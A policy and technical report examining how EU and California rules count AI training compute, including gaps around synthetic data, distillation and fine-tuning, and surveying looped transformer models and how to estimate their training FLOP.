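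Even careful providers face two further problems. First, the Commission excludes failed experiments in synthetic data but includes rejected samples, and a provider that threw away nine batches out of ten could describe the discarded batches as either. The 100-sample example suggests that all the batches count if the provider generated them to choose among them, while an experiment that produced nothing for training does not. Second, when a provider uses one private library of synthetic data for five models, the annex has no rule for dividing the compute used to generate it, so on the plain wording all of it counts toward each model.

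The exclusion for public data could also let a provider close to the threshold stay under it by publishing its synthetic data. The compute used to generate that data would no longer count, even though the model had learned the same things. Publishing would give the data to competitors, which will deter most companies, but perhaps not one that already releases its models openly.

### Teachers, tests and abandoned runs

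The European count leaves out some compute that improved a model, most clearly in distillation. A company could train a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then train a student model on its answers with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's cumulative total includes its own training and, if the answers are private, the compute used to generate them, but not the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, described the same gap in SB 53. A distilled model can rival its teacher with far less training compute, so a developer could release a capable model that the law doesn't cover. Curl suggested that officials may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but acknowledged that this would blur the line between models and that the compute would be hard to trace.

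A developer may still fall under the rules because of its teacher model. A company that trained a teacher with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer in California even if it never releases that model, although it would owe no transparency report for a student below the threshold. In Europe, the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Producing a student may or may not qualify, because the Act also exempts models used only for research and development before release. The Commission also defines a model's lifecycle broadly, to include everything the provider does with the model after the large pre-training run, and the guidelines mention distillation as a technique that makes one model hard to separate from the next. On a broad reading, a student could belong to its teacher's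 lifecycle and share its classification even though their compute totals stay separate.

Compute used for evaluations doesn't count as long as the evaluations remain "purely" diagnostic. If a red team provokes a model into bad answers and the developer then trains the model on the transcripts, the transcripts become private synthetic data and the compute used to generate them counts. The Commission excludes failed training runs, as do Erben and colleagues. The developer learns from these runs, but they contribute no parameters to the final model. A developer that restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from an abandoned run, must include the compute that produced it.

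### Inference for users

The European exclusions do not mention inference for users, but it stays out of the total because the Act counts computation "used for training" and the activities in recital 111 take place "prior to deployment". The general rule about computation that "contributed" to a model's capabilities explains what goes into a training total. It doesn't turn the use of a model into training, even when the model reasons at length or makes fifty parallel attempts at one problem. Erben and colleagues similarly exclude ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, because their framework leaves out improvements from techniques that change no parameters.

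Serving a user and training can overlap, however, when a provider saves the model's answers and later trains on them. Under the guidelines, providers should include the passes that generated private synthetic data, with no exception for data that a customer requested. The 100-billion-parameter model spends 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a long answer. If its provider trained on 50 million such answers, generating them would have taken 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. A provider that sampled several attempts and showed the customer only the best would arguably have to count the rejected ones as well. Computation could therefore enter the total months after it was done, and a provider that kept no record of it would have trouble estimating the amount.

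A looped model's extra passes likewise count during training but not after release. The exclusion for "recomputation of activations" does not cover the training loops. It covers a way of saving memory, in which developers delete some intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputation yields the same numbers, whereas a second loop uses the output of the first to compute new ones.

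### Models that learn while in use

Some methods change a model's parameters after release. A model may take a few learning steps on a user's documents before it answers, or keep learning from the tasks it performs.

The guidelines lean towards counting the compute a provider uses to make lasting changes to its model. The Commission treats all later development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens "before or after the model has been placed on the market", and expects providers to monitor their compute throughout. A provider could object that the recital refers to activities before deployment. The Commission could answer that the recital lists what the total "includes" without excluding anything else.

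Temporary changes are harder to classify. Suppose a service adjusts a copy of the model for one customer's question and then deletes the copy. The operations updated parameters, but the model everyone else uses stayed the same. Counting them would also make the total grow with the number of customers, which is the reason for leaving out ordinary inference. SB 53 covers only "material" modifications, and an adjustment that disappears after one answer may not be material, but neither text settles whether such operations count.

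### Fine-tuning by another company in Europe

When another company fine-tunes a model, the operations it uses do not count toward the original provider's total. The one-third rule determines whether the company becomes a provider itself. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the model's size, so a fixed number would have applied unevenly to small and large models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

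Under the rule, the same fine-tuning counts differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its provider uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission. If a customer does the same fine-tuning on its own copy, the modification amounts to 17 percent of the original compute, so the customer does not become a provider and nobody has to notify the Commission, even though the resulting model could be identical.

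When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it may be unclear which company did the training, because the customer supplies the examples but the provider holds the parameters. The Commission decides case by case and considers control over the parameters an important factor. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore have to count some of its customers' runs toward its own compute total.

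The final text doesn't settle whether a larger modification can bring a model under the presumption of systemic risk when the original was below the threshold. Suppose the customer uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 44 percent of the original compute and makes the customer a provider. The two amounts add up to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Under a scenario in the draft, such a sum could give the modified model systemic risk. The industry submission objected that companies might avoid small safety improvements for fear of crossing the threshold, and that they often don't know how much compute went into the original. The final section on modifiers omits this scenario and presumes systemic risk only where the original model already had it. But Annex A.1 still directs a provider that starts from existing parameters to include the compute that trained them. A customer who fine-tunes a model starts from existing parameters,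 so under that wording the presumption would apply.

### Whose compute counts in California?

SB 53 has no one-third rule, which leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute of the original training run. If it must, a small adjustment to a large open model could make the company a frontier developer.

Curl thinks the statute seems to count the original training run toward the total for a company that fine-tunes an existing model. The definition of a frontier model adds the original run to later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and a company that fine-tunes is a developer modifying an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative, covering the initial training and later fine-tuning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence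 Act* (2025) paraphrases the sentence as covering modifications "applied to the model", which leaves out who applies them. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told CIO Dive that companies fine-tuning large models in-house "may be subject to certain direct obligations".

The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It covers a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. If a company fine-tuned an open model with 10²² operations, it used only those operations, and someone else used the rest. On this reading, the fine-tuned model is still a frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer. The cumulative sentence would then stop a developer from splitting its own work into stages and reporting only the last one.

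The narrower reading seems better because it gives effect to the words "the person has used", but it isn't certain. The specification that the person has to meet refers back to the sentence about cumulative compute, and the legislators wrote "a preceding foundation model" when they could have written "its own". The duty to publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model has a similar gap, which *More on SB 53*, in the newsletter Out of Control, raises with the question "modified by whom?"

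Each reading has an awkward result. Curl's example of overreach under the broad reading is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family. If one of those models exceeded 10²⁶ operations and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb could owe the same duties as a company at the frontier of AI. Airbnb might not know that it owed them, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. A start-up with five employees could also become a frontier developer this way, since revenue affects only how heavy the duties are. Under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build products on open models, reach abilities at or near the frontier, and have few obligations under the Act.

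As a compromise, Curl proposes counting cumulative compute for the model but limiting the category of frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business. Curl expects the California Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. When the original developer keeps its compute figure secret, adding that compute would also do badly on early certainty and outside verification, two of the review criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

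In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California still had to make. Curl notes that New York's attorney general will face the same questions under the RAISE Act.

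## How looped models add computation without adding parameters

The compute totals used in law include a looped model's extra passes during training but not during use. How much this matters depends on how far an extra pass improves performance and whether a developer can keep adding passes after release. Since 2025, researchers have measured both on models much smaller than the ones legislators had in mind.

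A deeper model can carry out more steps of computation in sequence, but an ordinary model runs each layer once per token, so adding depth means adding parameters. A looped model adds depth by running some of its layers more than once per token.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) traces the idea of repeating a network's layers to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams sketched such a network at the end of their paper on backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The modern form began with the Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018). It repeatedly runs one shared block of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and lets each token leave the loop at a different point.

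### The path of one token

Huginn-3.5B is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, built by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers. To produce a token, it goes through these steps:

1. Two opening layers, the "prelude", turn the text so far into lists of numbers, e, that represent each token in context.
2. The model creates a starting state, s₀, from random numbers.
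3. A block of four layers takes e and the current state and computes a new state: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
4. The block repeats this r times with the same parameters, each time working on its own previous output.
5. Two closing layers, the "coda", turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With r = 32, the data passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores eight. The opening and closing layers hold about 1.5 billion parameters, and the repeated block holds another 1.5 billion. The model's remaining parameters form the table that maps tokens to numbers. Processing a token with 32 loops therefore takes about 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 ≈ 50 billion parameters' worth of computation, so Geiping and colleagues compare the computation the model needs with that of an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

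The block receives e in every loop because otherwise the input would influence only the starting point. Geiping and colleagues compare the process to gradient descent, a method that improves a solution step by step and needs the data at each step.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of loops. Huginn can also stop when another loop would change little. After each loop, it computes its next-token probabilities and compares them with those from the previous loop. If the difference is below a small threshold, it outputs a token. With this rule, moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions. Huginn's score on a conversation test hardly changed, at 5.56 with early stopping and 5.63 without. Other looped models have a small trained component, called an exit gate, that determines when to stop.

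A looped block has to learn to use its own output. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with a random number of loops at each step, averaging 32, so that it would work at many depths. Their first two attempts still failed. In one, the loops made the states of all the tokens nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well after one loop and after 32.

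### Loops and written reasoning

Most reasoning models spend extra computation by writing more text. Every intermediate result has to become a token before the next step can use it, and each token takes up memory for the rest of the answer. A looped model passes its whole state, 5,280 numbers per token in Huginn, to the next step without writing any text. Geiping and colleagues argue that this needs less memory and no special training examples of worked reasoning, and they hope it also suits kinds of thinking hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

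The intermediate steps produce no text for a user or an evaluator to read, and measures of reasoning effort based on token counts miss them. Ouro-2.6B is the larger of two looped models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. With four loops, it uses 2.63 times as many FLOP per token as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with more parameters, according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026). One answer can therefore use several times as much compute as another of the same length.

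### More loops with the same parameters

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens and then tested the finished model at different loop counts. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%.

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | MMLU (many academic subjects) | SciQ (science facts) |
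|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 24.9 | 91.5 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 93.6 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one loop and 35 percent with 32 loops. Scores on the easiest test levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on the harder ones kept improving.

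These figures exaggerate what looping adds, because a block trained for 32 loops is nearly useless after one. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a single-pass model with the same number of parameters on the same 180 billion tokens. It solved 1.8 percent of the GSM8K problems, against 9.0 percent for the looped model at the same stage. On ARC-Challenge, the looped model led by only 29.2 percent to 27.0 percent. The single-pass model used far less compute, so the comparison cannot show whether looping was the best use of the extra operations.

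Loops seem to improve a model's use of information more than its storage of information. Huginn's score on ARC-Challenge levelled off after 8 to 12 loops without worked examples in the prompt, but kept rising until about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. On a set of science questions, Huginn scored 38 percent from memory and 49 percent when the prompt supplied a relevant fact, which brought it close to a much better-trained model with twice its parameters. A small looped model with a search tool might therefore do better than expected for its size.

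Ouro had much more training than Huginn. Zhu and colleagues trained its two versions, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens, using eight loops at first and four later. Ouro repeats all its layers, whereas Huginn repeats only a middle block. Another team found that Ouro-1.4B with four loops averaged 67.4 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, slightly ahead of Qwen3-4B at 66.3. *Prioritize the Process* reports a larger lead on the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Ouro-2.6B solved 26.7 percent of the problems after reinforcement learning designed for loops, while Qwen3-4B, trained with a standard method, solved 3.3 percent. The models' training data also differed, so loops may explain only part of that lead.

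*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by training looped and ordinary models of equal size on the same data. Its looped models run the middle third of their layers eight times. At 1.3 billion parameters, looping raised the score on a benchmark suite from 25.5 to 28.4. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, about the same as the ordinary model with 1.3 billion.

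Looping thus replaced nearly half the parameters but required more operations. Running a third of the layers eight times takes 2/3 + 8/3 ≈ 3.3 times as many layer passes per token as running each layer once. The 770-million-parameter model therefore used about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2.6 billion parameters, twice the size of the one it matched.

Prairie and colleagues also asked how a developer who cannot enlarge a model should divide a fixed amount of training compute between data and loops. With 370 million parameters, using the compute for more data gave the higher score at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (16.8 against 15.2), but using some of it for loops gave the higher score at 1.28 × 10²⁰ FLOP (20.1 against 18.1). The best loop count grew roughly as compute to the power 0.4, so ten times the compute called for about 2.5 times as many loops.

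Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much lower limit in *LoopCoder-v2*. They trained four versions of a seven-billion-parameter coding model from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, half of them code. Each version ran its shared block a fixed number of times, from one to four, in both training and testing. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, the versions with one, two, three and four passes scored 43.0, 64.4, 27.6 and 22.4 percent. The subtitle's advice to loop "only once" means one pass beyond the ordinary one, or two in all.

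A second pass gained 21 points and a third lost 37, a larger swing than any other study described here found in separately trained models. The design partly explains this. To save time, the model runs several loops at once, so in later loops each token uses its neighbour's previous state instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit of each extra loop shrinks. Measurements inside the model fit this account. They showed that the second pass changed the predictions most and that later passes partly reversed earlier changes. The limit of two passes may therefore apply to this parallel design more than to looping in general.

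Loops and written reasoning also work together. When Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their two-pass model to write out its reasoning, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 35.4 to 62.3 percent. They report that written reasoning alone did not help the single-pass version on such tasks. A regulator who tested only one technique could underestimate their combined effect.

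### The same comparison at equal compute

For a law that counts operations, the more useful comparison holds compute equal. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. As they raised the loop count they shortened the repeated block, so every model executed 20 layers per token at nearly the same cost. They then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same data:

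effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the loop count. Running the block r times makes it worth r^φ times its parameters. If φ were 1, four loops would be as good as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues measured φ at 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, four loops make a block worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times its parameters with four times the operations, and eight loops make it worth 2.6 times its parameters with eight times the operations.

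In the paper's example, a looped model has 410 million parameters, about half of them in the block, and runs four loops. The formula gives roughly 200 + 1.9 × 210 ≈ 600 million effective parameters, close to the paper's figure of 580 million. Training the model takes about as much compute as training an unlooped model with 200 + 4 × 210 ≈ 1,040 million parameters, but it performs like one with about 580 million.

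By this measure, looping wastes training compute, because a model trained with the same FLOP total would be stronger without it. The gap in loss was about the same in a test with roughly 20 times as much compute. But φ depends on the training method. It fell to 0.38 when the developers computed the backward pass only for the last loops, a common way to save operations. It rose to 0.65 when they used hyperconnections, which let several streams of data run side by side between loops. A better method could raise it further.

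Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it hides differences between tasks. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped model with two ordinary ones, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same number of operations per token. The looped model stored 28 layers and ran the middle 12 of them eight times, for 112 layer passes in total. The final column, calculated from the paper's scores, gives the share of the gap between the two ordinary models that looping closed.

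| Benchmark | 0.73 billion parameters, one pass | 0.73 billion, looped | 2.9 billion, one pass | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

The looped model was almost as good as the larger one at school mathematics but far behind it at recalling facts, which fits the Huginn results. A single figure for how much looping helps will therefore overstate a looped model's knowledge and understate its reasoning.

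Looping is more attractive in mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only a few of a layer's many sub-networks, called experts. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes looping and experts as complementary because looping improves quality by adding compute at a fixed number of parameters, while experts improve it by adding parameters at fixed compute. A developer can combine them by looping some layers, narrowing all layers to offset the compute used by the extra passes, and adding experts to restore the parameters lost by narrowing.

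Huang and colleagues compared two expert models at equal FLOP, a looped one that stored 8 billion parameters and an ordinary one that stored 32 billion. The ordinary model scored higher on seven of ten benchmarks. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K and on questions about a given passage, and the two tied on MATH500.

*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, goes further by matching looped and non-looped models on operations per token, total parameters and the memory needed to run them. In one pair, the looped model ran the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. Its layers were 1,056 numbers wide instead of 1,280, and each had 288 experts instead of 192. Across a range of sizes, looped models reached a given loss with 6.8 to 18.0 percent less training compute. They also did better on most benchmarks than would be expected from their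 loss alone.

Two loops were best here too, by a small margin. The losses with one, two, three and four loops were 1.945, 1.926, 1.939 and 1.936. Because total compute was fixed, each extra loop required narrower layers, and beyond two loops the narrowing hurt performance more than the extra looping helped.

The SMELT result conflicts with the φ of Schwethelm and colleagues less than it seems, because only Schwethelm's looped models traded parameters for loops. Mixture-of-experts designs are common among large models, so SMELT is probably the better guide to what a large developer could gain.

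If the 18 percent saving held at the European threshold, a looped model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match an ordinary one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, and only the ordinary one would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. No experiment comes close to that scale. The SMELT fits are based on runs of up to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and according to the study, predictions for 10²⁵ would need training runs of that size. The saving would shift the effective threshold by only about a fifth, far less than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian figures.

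### Raising the loop count after training

The experiments suggest that a developer could not successfully train a model with four loops, declare the total compute, and then sell it with forty. Looping would threaten a compute threshold more seriously if this worked.

Prairie and colleagues trained models with an average of 2 to 12 loops and ran them with up to 24. Loss fell as the loop count approached the training average and then levelled off. Their fitted formula has the form

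loss = floor + Z × e^(−z × T/μ)

where T is the loop count in use, μ is the average in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. The floor depends on the training loops, the model's size and the data. Extra loops in use only shrink the second term, which is already small when T equals μ. A developer who wants a lower floor has to train with more loops, and those operations count. The formula also means that a model trained with more loops needs more of them in use to get near its floor.

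Other models got worse. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Ouro-1.4B on five sets of mathematics problems: the original, one that had received ordinary fine-tuning and one trained for stability. They ran each version with two, four and eight loops.

| Loops in use | Ouro-1.4B | With ordinary fine-tuning | With stability training |
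|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

Going from four loops to eight lowered the original model's score by 12 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made the drop larger because it improved the model at four loops without teaching it to run for more.

To find the cause, Yang, Han and colleagues trained tiny looped models to add four-digit numbers and tracked their states from loop to loop. How the states changed depended heavily on where in the block the model rescaled its numbers to keep them in range. In some designs the state grew with every loop until the next layer could no longer use it. In others it stayed within bounds but settled on a value that gave wrong answers. Prairie and colleagues traced crashes during training to similar growth.

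The remedy was to penalise instability during training. If each loop enlarges a small disturbance to the state, errors build up, but if each loop shrinks it, the state settles at a fixed point where further loops change nothing. The training method estimates the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in each loop, known as the spectral radius, and pushes it down, because a fixed point is stable when this factor is below one. It also varies the loop count at random. The addition model then stayed at 100 percent accuracy however many loops it ran. On the harder mathematics problems, going from four loops to eight still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

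Even a perfectly stable model gains nothing from more loops once it has settled. Stability therefore keeps a deployed model from getting worse when someone raises the loop count, but it does not give the developer hidden ability to release later.

Huginn may be an exception. Geiping and colleagues averaged its parameters from the end of training and reported that the resulting model scored 47 percent on GSM8K at 64 loops, twice the average used in training. The original model scored 42 percent at 32 loops under the same lenient scoring. Because both the parameters and the loop count changed, the result does not show how much of the gain came from each.

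Running a model with fewer loops than it was trained with uses less compute. Hegazy and colleagues trained their model with random loop counts and found that it kept about 92 percent of its accuracy with half the loops. A provider could use this to offer a cheaper service at busy times. An evaluator should therefore ask how many loops produced a given score, just as they should ask how long the model's written reasoning was.

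### Choosing the loop count for each token

A looped model that runs the same number of loops for every token uses much of the extra computation on tokens that were already easy to predict. You, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, using ordinary Qwen3 models that they had converted to looped models by further training. In an Ouro-style version, a second pass left the prediction almost unchanged for 52 percent of tokens and made it worse for 22 percent. The models with a fixed number of loops gained accuracy faster than the ordinary model as answers grew longer, but they were less accurate at equal compute.

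TaH2 adds a small component that decides after each pass whether a token needs another. During training, the system runs one pass beyond the point where the component would stop and checks whether the prediction improves, so the component learns when it has stopped too early. With a limit of eight passes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5 percent over ten benchmarks, compared with 37.7 percent for the ordinary version. It used 2.4 times as many FLOP per token as the ordinary version, whereas running eight passes on every token would have used about eight times as many.

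On AIME problems, the adaptive model's lead over the ordinary model grew from 2.8 points with a maximum of two passes to 3.9 with a maximum of eight. This is consistent with the plateau that Prairie and colleagues found, because You, Fu and colleagues trained a separate model for each maximum. At equal compute, the adaptive model beat the ordinary model's best AIME score by about 3.4 points.

The conversion by You, Fu and colleagues used 3.4 billion training tokens, while developers pre-train models on trillions. Even with eight passes per token, that is far less than a third of the original training compute, so a company that converted someone else's model this way would not become a provider under the European Commission's test. The gains so far are a few points on small models, but a little further training is a more realistic way to add loops after release than raising the loop count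 alone.

### Latency and memory

Each loop needs the result of the one before, so loops must run in order, and running a block four times takes about four times as long as running it once. Looping also increases memory use. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and a simple looped model needs a separate set for every loop. A model that stores 12 layers and runs them all twice needs half the parameter memory of a 24-layer model, but the same number of operations and the same size of cache.

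Developers have found several ways to reduce the extra delay and memory that looping requires. The parallel design in LoopCoder-v2 works on different loops of neighbouring tokens at the same time and reuses the first loop's cache, which keeps the delay and the cache close to those of a single pass. However, this design also creates the mismatch that made a third loop harmful. Geiping and colleagues let later loops overwrite the cache of earlier ones, and Huginn's conversation score did not fall even when the cache had room for only four loops. They also started each token from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops.

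A looped model compares well with an ordinary model that makes the same number of layer passes. Hegazy and colleagues' largest looped model stored 62 percent fewer parameters than the ordinary model and needed 59 percent less memory at its peak, but it took 10 percent longer to generate text and had a slightly higher loss at the standard amount of training data. Developers have a reason to accept this trade-off, since the computing speed of AI chips has grown much faster than their memory. Geiping and colleagues add that looped models need less communication between chips for each operation, which makes them easier to train over slower connections.

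None of these savings reduces the number of operations much, apart from stopping early. Overlapping two loops in time still means computing both.

### How large looped models have become

The largest looped model in these studies by stored parameters is the top of the SMELT range, which stores 54 billion. It uses only about 1.6 billion of them per token and trained on roughly 215 billion tokens, so its training run was small by current standards. SMELT also cites a 20-billion-parameter model from Gao and colleagues, who likewise found two loops best. LoopCoder-v2 trained on the most data, 18 trillion tokens. Training its two-pass version took about 10²⁴ FLOP if every token went through both passes, which is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

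None of the studies tests a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Huang and colleagues say doing so is beyond their budget. The studies also include no example of a frontier model that uses loops. This is only weak evidence that the leading closed models don't use them, because their makers rarely publish their architectures. ByteDance took part in SMELT, so at least one large commercial developer is studying the method.

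## Estimating the training compute of a looped model

The developer of a looped model has to estimate its total training compute in FLOP to find out which rules apply. When layers repeat, the usual shortcut can underestimate this total by enough that a model above a European threshold appears to be below it.

### The two methods in the guidelines

Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines lets providers choose any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

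training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model using 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

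In the architecture-based method, the provider calculates training compute from the model's design by multiplying the number of full passes (each a forward and a backward pass) by the number of operations in one full pass. For "some dense" large language models, the Commission accepts the shortcut of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

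With either method, every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The provider must judge its estimate to be accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure, and must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers must estimate compute before training is complete. Under this margin, if a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any report above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, the margin extends past the systemic-risk threshold, so the provider has good reason to refine its estimate before relying on it. The American state laws specify neither an estimation method nor a margin of error.

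### Where the factor of six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a dense language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of parameters, W, to get an output, y = Wx. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP per parameter per token.

The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size for every layer. One carries the error signal from y back to x for the previous layer to use. The other computes how much each parameter in W contributed to the error. Each adds two FLOP per parameter per token, so the forward and backward passes together take six, and training compute is 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens.

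The derivation assumes that each parameter is used once per token, which is false for a looped model. Erben and colleagues describe a similar problem with image models, which apply the same parameters to every part of a picture, so their compute also depends on the picture's size.

The correction is to multiply the parameters in the loop by the loop count. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* calls the result the unrolled parameter count:

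N_unrolled = N + (R − 1) × N_loop

N is the number of parameters the model uses for a token, N_loop is the number of those in the repeated block, and R is the loop count. Counting the repeated block once per loop gives N_unrolled = N + (R − 1) × N_loop. Training compute is then 6 × N_unrolled × D, where D is the number of training tokens. Many looped models have a small extra layer that feeds the original input into every loop, and Schwethelm and colleagues include its parameters in N_loop because it also repeats. If the developer varies the loop count at random during training, R can be the average loop count, since compute rises linearly with the number of loops.

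The Commission's general method gives the same answer, because the operations in a full pass include the repeated ones. A provider that applies the shortcut to a looped model therefore misapplies the annex, which offers the shortcut only for some dense models. Developers of large looped models already treat loops as a use of training compute. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which describes a looped model called Loopie, calls the number of loop steps "a direct allocation of pre-training FLOPs".

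### A model with 30 billion parameters

Suppose a dense model has 30 billion parameters, 20 billion of them in the loop, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With four loops, the model uses 10 + 4 × 20 = 90 billion parameters' worth of computation per token, and its training compute is 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With eight loops, it uses 10 + 8 × 20 = 170 billion, and its training compute is 1.53 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold for systemic risk.

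These totals assume that the backward pass covers every loop. Developers often stop it after the last few, because a backward pass through a loop requires the intermediate results from that loop, which take up memory. The earlier loops then run forward only and cost two FLOP per parameter instead of six. The rule for this case appears in the work of McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, who converted ordinary models into looped ones:

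training compute = (6 × N₁ + 2 × N₂) × D

N₁ is the number of parameters in passes that the backward pass covers, counting repeats, and N₂ is the number in forward-only passes. Prairie and colleagues use the same rule with the labels swapped, so putting one paper's figures into the other's formula gives a wrong total.

If the backward pass covers only the last two of the eight loops, N₁ is 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 billion and N₂ is 6 × 20 = 120 billion. Training then takes 6 × 50 + 2 × 120 = 540 billion FLOP per token, or 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

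| How the provider counts | Training compute (FLOP) | Range with a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, ignoring loops | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Four loops, full backward pass | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
| Eight loops, full backward pass | 1.53 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ to 1.99 × 10²⁵ |
| Eight loops, backward pass through the last two | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

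The two eight-loop models have the same architecture and number of parameters and take the same compute to run, but only one triggers the presumption. They differ in a training setting that nobody could determine from the finished model.

The 30 percent margin is too small to make the shortcut acceptable. The true total for eight loops is 5.7 times the shortcut's figure. With two loops, the shortcut stays within the margin only if the loop contains no more than 30 percent of the parameters, and the SMELT model that repeats 6 of its 12 layers exceeds that limit. Schwethelm and colleagues' models with two, four and eight loops have about 61, 41 and 31 percent as many parameters as an ordinary model that does nearly the same amount of computation, so the shortcut would give roughly those percentages of their true compute.

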